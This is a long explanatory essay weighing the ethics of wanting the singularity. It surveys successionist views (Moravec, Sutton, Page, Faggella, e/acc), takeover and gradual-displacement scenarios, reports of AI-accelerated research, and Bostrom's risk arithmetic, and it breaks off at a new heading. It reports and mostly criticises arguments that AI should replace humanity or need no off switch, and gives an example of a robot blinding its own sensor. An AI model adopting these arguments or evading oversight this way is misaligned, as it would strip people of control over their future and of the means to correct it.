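# Is it ethical to want the singularity? Whether to welcome a superintelligence that may use, displace or ignore humanity

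## What does it mean to want the singularity?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical period of very fast change that would begin once machines are more intelligent than humans and can improve themselves. It centres on a superintelligence, an artificial system that far exceeds the best humans in almost every kind of thinking. Nobody has built one, but some people hope that somebody will soon. Many of them expect it to bring humans cures, wealth and long lives. Others would welcome a superintelligence even if it used humans for its own ends, pushed them aside or outlived them. Successionism is the view that artificial minds should inherit the future from humanity, or that it would be good if they did.

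Whether it is ethical to want the singularity depends on what exactly a person wants and what she does about it. She may think that a world run by superintelligent machines would be good. She may also think that a decent person can want such a world. It doesn't follow that a company or a government may bring it about for everybody, just as being right that the street would look better without my neighbour's wall doesn't entitle me to knock it down.

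### The feedback loop

The usual account of how a singularity would happen goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966, often dated to 1965) opens with outright advocacy: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." Good meant a machine that can far surpass any human, however clever, in all intellectual activities, which is close to what people now call a superintelligence. His argument has three steps.

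1. People build a machine that outdoes them at every intellectual task.
2. Designing machines is one of those tasks, so the machine designs a better machine than people could.
3. The better machine is also a better designer, so it produces a better successor still, and the cycle repeats.

Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

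The mathematician John von Neumann spoke in the 1950s of technical progress approaching some singularity in human history, but he seems to have meant ordinary progress. The word took on its present meaning in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), which tied it to the creation of minds greater than human ones. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, chose the term because he thought forecasting breaks down at a point "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He saw four ways to reach it: computers that wake up, large networks that wake up, brain-computer links so close that their users count as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human brain. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

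Vinge also distinguished two kinds of superhuman intelligence. Weak superhumanity is a mind like a human one that runs much faster, while strong superhumanity differs in kind. He argued that a dog's mind, sped up to live through a thousand years of dog life, would probably still not arrive at a single human insight. He thought that most speculation dealt with the weak kind, and that the strong kind was the better guide to what would follow the singularity.

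A person can accept all three of Good's steps and still doubt the explosion, because the pace of the cycle depends on both the speed of research and the amount of research each improvement takes. Suppose the first improvement takes twelve months and every improvement doubles the speed of research. If each one needs the same amount of work, the next three take six months, three months and six weeks, and any number of further improvements fit within two years of the start. If each needs twice as much work as the one before, the extra work cancels the extra speed, and every improvement takes twelve months. If each needs three times as much, the second takes eighteen months and the third twenty-seven, so progress slows down even though the machines keep getting better.

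### Four outcomes for humans

Vinge complained that Good had described runaway machine intelligence but not pursued its "most disturbing consequences". He wrote that such a machine would no more be anyone's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. Four broad outcomes for humans could follow.

- Humans benefit and keep control. The superintelligence does the research and runs the factories, while people decide what all of it is for and can stop it. Good's docile machine belongs here.
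- The superintelligence uses humans as means. It keeps them, or minds like theirs, because they are good for something, much as people keep cattle and laboratory mice.
- The superintelligence ignores humans, and they lose their place. It need not dislike them. The planner of a motorway has nothing against hedgehogs. People might live on for a long time in whatever room the machines had no use for, with no say in anything large.
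- Humans cease to exist. A superintelligence might kill them. Or they might stop having children, in which case everybody alive could live out a full life and the species would still be gone in little more than a century.

Replacement means an outcome in which artificial beings exist instead of humans, whether through killing, displacement or a voluntary end to births. These paths may lead to the same final state of the world, but they differ greatly in who gets hurt along the way.

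Vinge thought human extinction might not be the scariest outcome, and he asked readers to consider the ways people treat animals. He found some of the cruder physical abuses implausible, but he pictured minds of roughly human ability serving as parts of larger systems, some of them doing only signal processing. These minds would be artificial, though he thought they might be the closest thing to a human still around.

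The four outcomes are hard to separate. Humans could be well off without being in control. In the best future Vinge could think of, humans who chose to stay unaltered would be treated kindly, perhaps with the *appearance* of being masters of "godlike slaves". Neglect could turn into extinction if the machines take over the land or the air. Vinge's greatest hope was that humans would become their own successors by enlarging their minds, but he doubted that a mind grown great enough would have much sympathy for the person it started as. If every human did this, there might be no humans left even though nobody had died, and it is not obvious which of the four outcomes that would be.

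Someone who says she wants the singularity probably has one outcome in mind, but building a superintelligence is a gamble over all four, and experts dispute the odds. She can consistently prefer a future in which humans flourish with a docile superintelligence to the world as it is, and the world as it is to the gamble. Whether she "wants the singularity" then depends on whether the phrase refers to that future or to the gamble.

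### Hoping, advocating and building

People can also want the singularity in different ways. Hoping for it means only wanting it to happen. Advocating it means trying to influence other people through essays, votes, lobbying or money. Building towards it means doing or paying for the work that makes it more likely.

Suppose a sixty-year-old software engineer has a fatal lung disease. He hopes a superintelligence arrives within three years and finds a cure, since nothing else will save him. He also thinks there is a fair chance that it would kill his grandchildren, so he signs a petition for a moratorium and turns down a job at an AI company. He can consistently hope for a superintelligence without advocating for one or helping to build it.

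A company can also speed up AI development while its chief executive calls for a slowdown. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, urged his industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that outside evaluators then estimated that his company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. Commentators called this contradictory. A developer can argue that everyone should build AI slowly and still build it quickly because it believes its rivals will not stop when it does, though that belief may not excuse building it.

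Vinge had offered a general form of that belief in 1993. He argued that if the singularity can happen, it will, because every advance in automation brings such an advantage in business, war and even art that a government that forbids it only ensures that someone else gets it first. For a person who accepts this, there is little point in arguing for or against the singularity, but it is still worth arguing about how it starts. Vinge thought people had some freedom to set the initial conditions, since "we are the initiators". Despite his optimism about technology, he was also uneasy, and said he would sometimes be more comfortable looking at these events from a thousand years away than from twenty.

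### Some terms from moral philosophy

A moral patient is a being whose interests matter morally for its own sake. Most people think a dog is one and a toaster is not, so they think kicking a dog can wrong it but kicking a toaster can only damage it. Moral status is how much, and in what way, a being's interests and rights count. A scientist who would give a lethal drug to a mouse but never to a child may regard both as moral patients, but he gives the child higher status. Nobody has settled whether an artificial mind could be a moral patient. If it could not, a future with only machines might contain nobody for whom anything went well or badly.

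An axiology is a theory that ranks outcomes from worse to better. One that adds up happiness, for example, ranks a world of ten billion happy people above a world of five billion equally happy people. Such a ranking does not by itself determine what anyone may do. A surgeon who kills one patient for organs that will save five others leaves more people alive, but hardly anyone thinks he may do it.

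Theories of value differ on whether a good outcome has to be good *for* someone in particular. On a person-affecting view, an outcome's value depends on how it affects particular people. In arguments about when to build a superintelligence, that usually means people already alive. A cure that arrives in 2035 rather than 2045 is better because it saves patients who would have died in between. On an impersonal view, an outcome can be better even if it is better for nobody who would otherwise exist. The birth of a happy child, for example, can improve the world even though no one would have missed out if her parents had stayed childless. The two views can lead to opposite verdicts on human extinction that comes about peacefully because nobody wants children any more.

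Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the aims that its makers or users intend. A cleaning robot meant to remove dirt is misaligned if it covers its own camera so that it no longer detects any. Alignment would not guarantee a good outcome, since a system that faithfully pursued a tyrant's aims would also be aligned.

### AI research by AI in late 2026

The question has become practical because AI companies now use their own systems to build the next ones, a partial version of Good's loop. The closest outside look so far is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, released on 5 November after eleven weeks of work with the company's internal data. Since October 2025, the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown at an estimated 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval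 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models had not caused the change, and it attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Luisa Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, puts METR's best guess for AI's share of the acceleration at about 80%. She adds that Anthropic has since stated, in the filing for its stock-market listing, that it has crossed its own threshold, at which AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one.

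The size of the effect is open to doubt. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose objection Rodriguez reports, points out that one of the models, Mythos, came from a much bigger training run, and that bigger runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. Adjusted for that jump, the scores show progress only about 1.4 times as fast. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that the scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part of its analysis that was not redacted. That reply is fair, but Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers cannot check it. The scores also cover only tasks that are easy to grade, and messier work may have sped up less. Some acceleration therefore looks well supported, but a doubling somewhat less so.

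There is no evidence yet of a self-sustaining loop of AI improvement. The *Technical primer* published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) on 30 November 2026 notes that "recursive self-improvement" often means a process that needs no human intervention. According to the primer, AI systems now write code, run experiments and in some projects test their own ideas, while people still set the research priorities and decide which results to pursue. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish, in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), said METR had concluded that AI cannot yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model. Experiments that automate more of the loop have had modest results. elDiarioAR's *¿Puede la IA crearse a sí misma?* describes one in which a tool steered the training of a mid-sized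 language model through four rounds and made moderate gains. In the same article, Peter Bentley of University College London dismisses as nonsense the idea that an AI will start producing ever better AIs by itself, because continual improvement would also require more hardware and hard tests in the real world.

METR, by contrast, saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck in computing power, data or algorithms over the next twelve months, though it expressed little confidence in this assessment, which changed several times as more information came in. Its central finding is that its trend line for AI progress became about twice as steep around October 2025. This is one doubling of speed, and an intelligence explosion of the kind Good described would take several more, each arriving sooner than the last. METR says it cannot rule out much faster progress within six months.

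## Who has welcomed it, and do their reasons hold?

Successionism is older than any of today's AI companies. Its best-known early statement is *Mind Children* (1988), by Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. He argued that human genes, after four billion years of competing with one another, had "finally outsmarted themselves" by producing a species able to build its own replacement (quoted in Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*). Moravec thought people should be glad of this. He called the machines the children of our minds, and expected them to work for humans for a while and then leave to seek their fortunes while "we, their aged parents, silently fade away". He also described how people could avoid fading away, by having a robot surgeon replace their brains with a computer simulation, one layer at a time.

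In *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* (*Scientific American*, 1994), Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research at MIT, answered that they would, but that they would be our children. Much of the article is about people replacing worn-out parts of their bodies and brains with better ones, so at least some of his robots would once have been human.

Moravec and Minsky thus mixed two hopes that later writers have tried to separate. Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, distinguishes people who want AI systems to replace humanity from people who want humans to become "posthumans" by merging with machines or uploading their minds. Torres, a philosopher and historian who has written a book on human extinction, opposes both groups and thinks both would end the species. That may be true in the biological sense, but a woman who chooses to upload her mind (if that is possible,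 and if she is still herself afterward) has not suffered what she would suffer if a machine killed her for her atoms. Both hopes, however, threaten people who want neither. Ray Kurzweil, a futurist who looks forward to merging, has argued that anyone who declines to upgrade "won't be around for very long to influence the debate" (quoted in Torres, 2026, *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*).

Eliezer Yudkowsky, now one of the best-known opponents of building superintelligence, was at first in favour of it. As a teenager he wrote *Staring into the Singularity* (1996), in which he looked forward to the singularity as the way out of disease, poverty and death. In a series of blog posts in 2008, he explained that he had believed a clever enough mind would work out what is right and then do it, so nobody needed to give it good aims first. He gave up this view in the early 2000s. He came to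 see intelligence as skill at reaching goals, and concluded that a system could have any amount of that skill while pursuing something worthless. He later wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) with Nate Soares.

Torres nevertheless counts Yudkowsky among those who want a digital future, and quotes him as willing to sacrifice "all of humanity" if that were the only reliable way to get superintelligent AIs into it. That startling statement concerns a hypothetical trade with a guaranteed result. Yudkowsky believes that building superintelligence as things stand would kill everyone and achieve nothing of value. He therefore campaigns against building it, which is consistent with ranking the hypothetical outcome highly.

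The computer scientist Hugo de Garis expected the disagreement to end in a war that could kill billions. In *The Artilect War* (2005) he divided people into Cosmists, who want to build godlike machines he called artilects, and Terrans, who would fight to stop them. De Garis sided with the Cosmists, though uneasily.

### From Page to the "Worthy Successor"

Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, defended the idea in a well-known argument with Elon Musk, which the physicist Max Tegmark recounts in his book *Life 3.0*. Page argued that cosmic evolution leads naturally to digital life, that people should want it to, and that digital minds left free would almost certainly bring about a good future. He accused Musk of speciesism for disagreeing. According to Garrison Lovely's *My Cover Story in Jacobin*, Page reportedly also called efforts to protect human consciousness "sentimental nonsense". Vox's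 *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) dates the argument to 2015. The Wall Street Journal essay extracted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* dates it to 2017, probably because Tegmark's book came out that year.

Page seems never to have published this argument, so the public knows it only from other people's accounts, and Musk has been his competitor in AI for years. The accounts also leave open whether Page was only predicting that freed machines would almost certainly produce a good future, or also saying that human extinction would be fine if that prediction were wrong.

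Richard Sutton, a professor at the University of Alberta, has been more explicit. He helped found reinforcement learning, in which AI systems learn from rewards, and won the Turing Award in 2025. In a 2015 talk quoted by Lovely, Sutton asked his audience to suppose that everything fails and AI kills everyone. He then asked whether it would be so bad if humans were not the "final form of intelligent life". In his July 2023 talk *AI Succession*, he argued that succession is inevitable, that AI could "displace us from existence" and that people should not resist. He told Lovely that biological extinction was beside the point, since humanity's understanding and consciousness could go on "without meat humans". Yoshua Bengio, who also won the Turing Award, replied in Lovely's article, excerpted in *Can Humanity Survive AI*, that this was playing dice with humanity's future.

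In 2025 David A. Price asked Sutton, for the Wall Street Journal essay, whether he would be at peace with AIs deciding to wipe out humanity. Sutton replied that there was nothing sacred about human DNA and that most species go extinct eventually. If humans were holding the universe back from being the best it could be, he said, "it would be OK". The headline of Landymore's article about the essay, *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, overstates this, because Sutton was speaking openly and his approval depended on a very large "if". More seriously, Sutton offered no way to tell whether humans are holding the universe back, and an AI that wanted them out of the way would have reason to tell them they are.

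Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began in 2022 as an internet movement for developing AI as fast as possible. Its founder, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, known online as Based Beff Jezos, calls it a "meta-religion" of faith in the universe's drive towards more intelligent systems. He has written that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". Vox lists rich sympathisers: the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who named e/acc thinkers among his "patron saints", Garry Tan of the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, who invested in Verdon's company, and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who told Verdon "you cannot outaccelerate me". Their enthusiasm for speed is poor evidence that they want a world without people. Andreessen has even called slowing AI down a form of murder because of the human deaths that AI could have prevented, an argument that assumes human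 deaths matter.

People who want the singularity have started to meet. In September 2025 Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, held an invitation-only symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences on building a "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to replace humanity. The guests included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and think tanks that shape American AI policy. Vox's reporter attended on condition that she named only the keynote speakers. Faggella compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that currently carries it, and suggested that if AI could carry the flame much further, people should perhaps let it. Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, reads him as saying that humans have a duty to create a superior species and then step aside. David Shapiro once believed much the same but no longer does.

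Over drinks afterwards, the guests disagreed about what they hoped for. Some wanted to improve humans and preserve some version of them. A biologist wanted AI to design a merger between humans and machines and then direct its own evolution. He said only a select group of humans would survive. A researcher from a major AI company did not mind if no humans survived. He said the human spirit would live on in some sense because AI systems had learned from human text, and "on the cosmic level, I'm okay with it". The only dissenting speaker Vox names was Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, who wanted AI to remain a tool. Faggella told him this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him.

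Altman's position has changed, at least in tone. In a 2017 blog post, *The Merge*, quoted in Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions*, he guessed that humans would either be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" or find a way to merge with it. (A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and hands over to the main software.) On 1 May 2026 he wrote that OpenAI wants to build tools "to augment and elevate people, not entities to replace them". Torres does not believe him, and concludes that on Altman's own account AI will enslave people and then eliminate them. Altman never gave that account; in 2016 he said that one side would enslave the other if there was *no* merge, and the merging he had in mind ranged from uploading brains to becoming close friends with a chatbot. But Torres has a point about the word "replace". If it covers turning people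 into software, Altman's 2017 and 2026 statements are hard to reconcile, and OpenAI has obvious reasons to sound reassuring while people worry about their jobs.

Musk seems to have moved in the opposite direction. He had defended humans against Page, but eleven years later, in October 2026, he posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars "is a great success condition for a biological bootloader". Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, reports that many readers, including the AI critic Gary Marcus, took this to mean that he was ready to replace humans with machines. In his one-line post, Musk didn't say what should happen to humans afterwards.

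### How many people believe it?

Nobody seems to have surveyed AI researchers on whether they would welcome succession. Lovely cites a 2022 survey in which nearly half of machine-learning researchers put the chance of human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity, at 10 percent or more. Those estimates don't measure whether the researchers would welcome such an outcome.

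The remaining evidence is testimony. Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist at Microsoft, told Price that AI researchers often discussed such ideas at dinners and parties. He thought that few people held them but that those few had great influence. The writer Jasmine Sun, in an interview summarised by Zershaaneh Qureshi, is troubled that prominent voices in AI cannot agree that humans should stay in control. Vox says the view is not fringe. A reporter who has just met many successionists may overestimate how common they are, and people who know the view is taboo may hide it from a pollster, so estimates could be too high or too low. Lanier's is probably the safest.

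A milder attitude seems to be more widespread. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, reports a conversation with a man who builds AI at one of the big companies. He expected an AI, hopefully a benevolent one, to rule humanity permanently. "It's not my preferred outcome," he told her, but he saw no other option once superintelligence arrived, and he preferred it to everyone dying. Teslo, who had lived in San Francisco for three weeks, found this way of thinking common there. Parekh (2026), in *AI: 'Handoverism'*, records a new word for the idea that humanity will or should give control to AI gently and by choice. The word covers people who expect this handover as well as those who favor it, and Teslo's acquaintance expected it with regret.

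### "It will happen anyway"

Sutton does not regret it. He thinks succession is coming and that people should stop resisting. If the reason for welcoming it is that it is coming, the argument goes like this:

1. Machines more intelligent than humans will end up directing the world, whatever anyone does.
2. People should welcome whatever will happen regardless of what they do.
3. So people should welcome being succeeded by machines.

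In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton gave four reasons for something like the first premise: humanity has no single authority that could decide for it, researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works, they will not stop at the human level, and over time the most intelligent beings will gain the most resources and power.

In *The Silent Consensus*, a lecture given in a personal capacity, the OpenAI strategist Dean Ball describes how this might happen without any revolt. He imagines a company whose AI systems do the research, negotiate the contracts and allocate the capital. If human managers only slow the company down, competition rewards the owners for removing them. Each decision makes sense to the people who make it, but once enough firms have done the same, humans have lost control of the economy.

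This is a good account of why people might lose control if they carry on as they are. The first premise makes a much stronger claim, because it covers everything that anyone could do. Sutton is right that no world government exists, but countries still agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. They would lose far more by giving up advanced AI than they did by giving up some refrigerants, so the precedent is only mildly encouraging. Sutton's claim about intelligence and power is also less secure than it sounds, because although humans dominate chimpanzees, the cleverest humans do not generally dominate other humans.

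Ball himself rejects the outcome and proposes ways to avoid it. According to The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*, these include restricting access to AI to a trusted few and perhaps nationalising the industry. The student magazine objects that this would create a monopoly run to everyone else's disadvantage. That may be true, and the proposals may not be worth adopting. But people who rejected them for that reason would be choosing to let the machines take over because the alternatives were too unpleasant, so they could no longer claim they had no choice.

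Even if the first premise is true, the second is false. A ninety-year-old woman with a failing heart will die soon whatever her doctors do. Her family may accept this, stop asking for more operations and spend the time with her instead, without being pleased that she is dying. In the same way, evidence about whether the singularity will happen (market competition, falling costs, the absence of a world government) doesn't bear on whether it would be good. Teslo's acquaintance shows that a person can accept the first premise completely and reject the conclusion without contradicting himself.

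A more sensible argument is that if succession is coming, fighting it might waste effort or make the machines' rise more violent, so people would do better to prepare a decent handover. Altman's remark that any version without a merge will have conflict is an argument of this kind. It gives a reason to change tactics if resistance would both fail and make things worse, but neither Altman nor Sutton has shown that. Even then, it is a reason to limit the damage, not to welcome succession. Timing also matters, because if succession is only inevitable within ten thousand years, that gives nobody a reason to help bring it about by 2030.

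### "It is the next step in evolution"

Page, Verdon and Faggella offer something that could actually make succession good. Their shared thought can be set out as follows:

1. Over billions of years the universe has produced first matter, then life, then intelligent life.
2. Artificial minds would carry this development a step further.
3. Whatever carries it further is good, and holding it back is wrong.
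4. So it would be good for artificial minds to succeed humans, and wrong to hold them back.

The first premise is true as a rough history of one line of descent, but evolution as a whole is not heading in that direction. Natural selection favours whatever leaves more copies of itself, and brains have only sometimes helped with that. Tapeworms descend from animals with guts and thrive without them, and most living things on Earth are still microbes. Verdon hopes to find the direction in physics, in a universe that drives matter towards ever more intelligent forms, but he calls this faith, which seems accurate.

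The second premise fails differently, because it uses "cosmic evolution" too broadly to give a reason for building superintelligence rather than banning it. Companies build AI systems on purpose, with engineers and budgets, and if that counts as cosmic evolution, it is hard to see what wouldn't. A treaty banning superintelligence would also be the work of creatures that evolved, as would a mob's attack on data centres.

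The argument depends mostly on the third premise. Page reportedly expected many kinds of intelligence to compete for resources and the best to win. The winner would be the best at getting resources, but it might not be the best in the sense of being wise, happy or kind. Australians brought in cane toads to eat beetles, and the toads have spread across a large part of the continent, poisoning other animals. No one concludes that Australia ought to belong to them. Price describes the cheerful apocalyptics' view as a version of "might makes right". That is harsh on Sutton, who talks about the best possible universe and not merely about who wins, but it is fair to anyone who treats winning as proof of value. Yudkowsky also made this inference from cleverness to goodness as a teenager, and later retracted it.

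Shapiro, being generous to his former allies, makes a related slip when he calls a scheme of Tegmark's "entirely unassailable". The scheme has three stages: organisms largely dictated by their genes (Life 1.0), humans, who can also learn (Life 2.0), and machines that can redesign both their software and their hardware (Life 3.0). It works well enough as a classification, but it sorts beings by how much of themselves they can change, and a higher number on that scale doesn't indicate greater worth.

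Successionists can make their case without appealing to evolution. They can say that consciousness is precious and that artificial minds could make the universe better by having far more of it or better kinds. Faggella's torch and Sutton's "if" both amount to this argument, which is a serious one. But it depends on questions that evolution does not help answer: whether the machines would be conscious, whether their lives would be good, and whether a better total could justify what happened to the people who were in the way.

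### "They are our children"

The comparison that Moravec and Minsky made is still the most appealing of the three, perhaps because it draws on a loss that most people already accept. Parents die and their children take over the house. In full, the argument runs:

1. Advanced AI systems would be humanity's children, since humans make them and they learn from human culture.
2. Good parents accept that their children will grow beyond their control and one day take their place.
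3. The children's being artificial makes no relevant difference.
4. So humans should accept that AI systems will grow beyond their control and take their place.

Sutton uses the comparison between AI and children to argue against an off switch. He asked Price whether, if you had a child, you would want a button to turn it off if it did the wrong thing. The economist Robin Hanson, in *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), uses the comparison to answer the fear that AI systems will develop strange values. He argues that our biological descendants will also have strange values eventually. A Roman senator would find much of modern Rome shocking, and people today have no better guarantee that they would approve of the world in the year 4000.

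The philosopher John Danaher gives the most careful version in *Why we should create artificial offspring*. His five-step argument builds on fellow philosopher Samuel Scheffler's idea that the lives of people today get much of their meaning from the lives that will follow.

1. The existence of human-like lives after our deaths is an important source of meaning in our own lives.
2. We have reason to pursue projects that are more likely to sustain what gives our lives meaning.
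3. So we have reason to pursue projects that make those later lives more likely.
4. Artificial offspring are more likely than biological offspring to provide later lives of the right kind.
5. So we have reason to create artificial offspring.

His reason concerns the present generation's own lives, and he says that other moral duties could outweigh it. Most of his paper defends the fourth step. He thinks it matters that later generations care about the kinds of thing we care about, not that they share our genes. Artificial offspring could carry on science, art and the relief of suffering with fewer weaknesses, and could survive journeys between stars that would kill a human. No woman would have to bear the burdens of pregnancy to produce them, and they need not inherit diseases or feel pain as humans do.

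Danaher tests this with a thought experiment in which the next generation consists entirely of artificial beings like Data, the android in *Star Trek*, and a disaster will destroy them thirty days after your death. He expects you to feel much the same despair as you would about a human generation. Many readers will feel something, but that doesn't show that artificial offspring are as good a continuation as human ones. I can be appalled at a great library burning down and still not want the library instead of grandchildren. To make his case, Danaher would have to ask people whether they would mind having artificial offspring instead of human ones.

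Danaher also dismisses the worry about consciousness too quickly. He points out that nobody can observe another mind directly, human or artificial, so we judge by behaviour. He therefore thinks we should worry no more that artificial offspring might feel nothing than that future humans might. But we also know that other humans have the same kind of brain as we do, and that it grew in the same way. A system that learned to talk from human writing might describe a headache accurately because people have written about headaches, so its description is weaker evidence that it has had one than a person's would be.

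Danaher's position is far from successionism. He says it is very important to his argument that artificial offspring not differ drastically from us, because they might otherwise stop caring about human projects. He wants their abilities to be within the human range or slightly beyond it, which rules out superintelligence. He also wants artificial offspring to exist alongside biological ones, not replace them.

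Creating artificial offspring makes it more likely that somebody survives only if the project adds little danger of its own. Suppose that human descendants alone have an 80 percent chance of surviving some future danger, and that artificial offspring would have an independent 50 percent chance. With both, the chance that somebody survives is 90 percent, because both groups fail only 10 percent of the time (0.2 × 0.5). If the project also brings a 15 percent risk of destroying everyone before that danger arrives, the chance falls to 76.5 percent (0.85 × 0.9), which is worse than having no artificial offspring. With these invented numbers, the project does more harm than good once that risk exceeds about 11 percent. Danaher replies to worries about dangerous robots that people should proceed with care, so his own argument depends heavily on that care keeping the risk low.

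The general argument from parenthood goes wrong in its second and third premises. Parents do accept that their children will take their place, but the children don't usually force them out. My parents will die of old age whether or not I exist. If I threw them out of their house at fifty because I could make better use of it, being their son wouldn't help justify it. In the outcomes that Sutton says might be OK, people lose years of life so that their successors can take over, which doesn't happen when one human generation follows another.

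Moravec's image of aged parents fading away leaves out humanity's other children. A baby born today has a claim on the future too, and AI systems might deprive her of it. A mother who lets one child drive another out of the house does not deserve admiration for being unpossessive. The image also treats all of humanity as the parents, although a few companies are building the systems and most people had no say. Those people could reasonably question why they should give up their place to a child they did not choose to have.

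Sutton's point about the off switch is harder to settle. If an AI system were a moral patient, switching it off might wrong it, and the comparison with a child helps show this. But human children do not grow up free of control. Parents stop toddlers from running into the road, schools and relatives spend years teaching children to live with others, and if an adult starts killing people, the police may stop him by force. Society can do without an off switch for people because no single person is stronger than everyone else together, which might not be true of a superintelligence.

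Hanson's point survives these objections, within limits. Someone who is relaxed about human descendants having unrecognisable values in ten thousand years can't object to AI systems merely because their values will be unfamiliar, but she can still object to the speed of the change. Over ten thousand years, each generation gets to argue with its children, keep what it can and live out its natural life. A handover within a decade would leave people no chance to do this. If an asteroid were going to kill everybody anyway, the comparison with children would offer real consolation, because leaving behind beings who cared about what we had cared about would be better than leaving nothing.

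### Why the idea spreads

In *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit offers an explanation for why intelligent people find such weak arguments attractive. He draws on cultural evolution, the theory that ideas spread and change partly according to how well they suit the people who pass them on. People who build AI while believing that it may be catastrophic suffer from cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that clash. Kulveit expects this discomfort to grow as powerful AI gets closer, and to be worst for people socially close to those building it. Stories that relieve the discomfort therefore spread. The ideal story casts AI workers as heroes on the right side of history and promises a good future.

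Kulveit mentions several beliefs that can justify working on AI despite the danger, including that it is better if the good guys build it, that one has to be near the work to make it safer, and that the risk isn't that high. He regards successionism as a less common justification, put together from ideas already in circulation. It has an appeal the others lack for someone who cannot persuade himself that the risk is low, because the worst case would then count as a success.

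The account is plausible and fits the AI researcher on the hotel balcony fairly well, but it fits others less well. Moravec published in 1988, when nobody was close to building such a machine, though Kulveit can treat him as a source of the raw material. Yudkowsky spent years trying to build a superintelligence and moved away from the view, against the pressure Kulveit describes. If the account is right, successionism should be more common among people who work on the most advanced systems than among other computer scientists, but no one can know whether it is without a survey.

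Even if the prediction came true, it would not show that successionism is false. Rejecting a claim merely because of its origin is the genetic fallacy. A man may believe that his house is worth a million because he badly wants to retire, and it may still be worth a million; the way to find out is to have someone value the house. But a belief's origin can affect how much other people should make of the fact that someone holds it. If AI researchers would have come to favour succession whether or not it was good, then their favouring it is hardly evidence that it is good, however much they know about AI.

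The same caution applies to everyone else. Lanier has heard AI researchers dismiss people who favour humans over AI as victims of a "mind virus", and has heard at conferences that having children makes people excessively committed to the human species. The claim about parents is the same type of explanation as Kulveit's, applied to the other side. It may be correct, since evolution probably left few parents indifferent to whether their children survive. But it doesn't show that parents are wrong to care about humanity's survival, just as a researcher's need to think well of his job doesn't show that he is wrong to welcome humanity's end.

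## How much risk of death would it be worth to people now alive?

The engineer with the fatal lung disease hopes for a superintelligence because no doctor can save him, not because he wants machines to inherit the Earth. Everyone else is in the same position, but with more time. About 170,000 people die every day, and a system far better than any human at biology might learn how to prevent most of those deaths, including those from old age. If it could, every year of delay would mean tens of millions of preventable deaths. Someone who cares only about the humans now alive could therefore want the singularity soon, even though it might kill them.

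In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) tries to work out how large a risk this could justify. Yudkowsky and Soares called their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Bostrom answers that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is offered a bypass operation. Unlike someone who refuses to play Russian roulette, she is still in danger if she refuses. Her risk of dying on any one day is small, but it adds up. The operation might kill her, but if she survives it, she gains many healthy years. When she should have it depends on how fast she is getting worse and how fast surgeons are getting better.

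The comparison works well for one person's prospects but less well for humanity's, because patients who die of heart disease leave other people behind, while a failed launch might leave nobody. Bostrom deliberately takes a person-affecting view and leaves future generations and the welfare of digital minds for other work.

### Launch now or never

In the simplest model there are two options, to launch a superintelligence today or never to launch one. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left, since global life expectancy at birth is roughly 73 and the median age is a little over 30. With it, Bostrom supposes, medicine would hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year. At that rate people would live for another 1,400 years on average. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises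 life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below about 97 percent.

The gain need not be so enormous. If a superintelligence added only 20 years, so that people had 60 left instead of 40, the tolerable risk would still be 33 percent. If life also became twice as good, it would be 67 percent. The general rule is

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁)/(q₁ × m₀)

where m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ are the quality of life before and after.

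These figures are averages, which can obscure how likely each person is to die immediately. At a 96 percent risk of death, launching gives each person an expected 56 years of life, compared with 40 otherwise, even though she would almost certainly die today.

### When to launch

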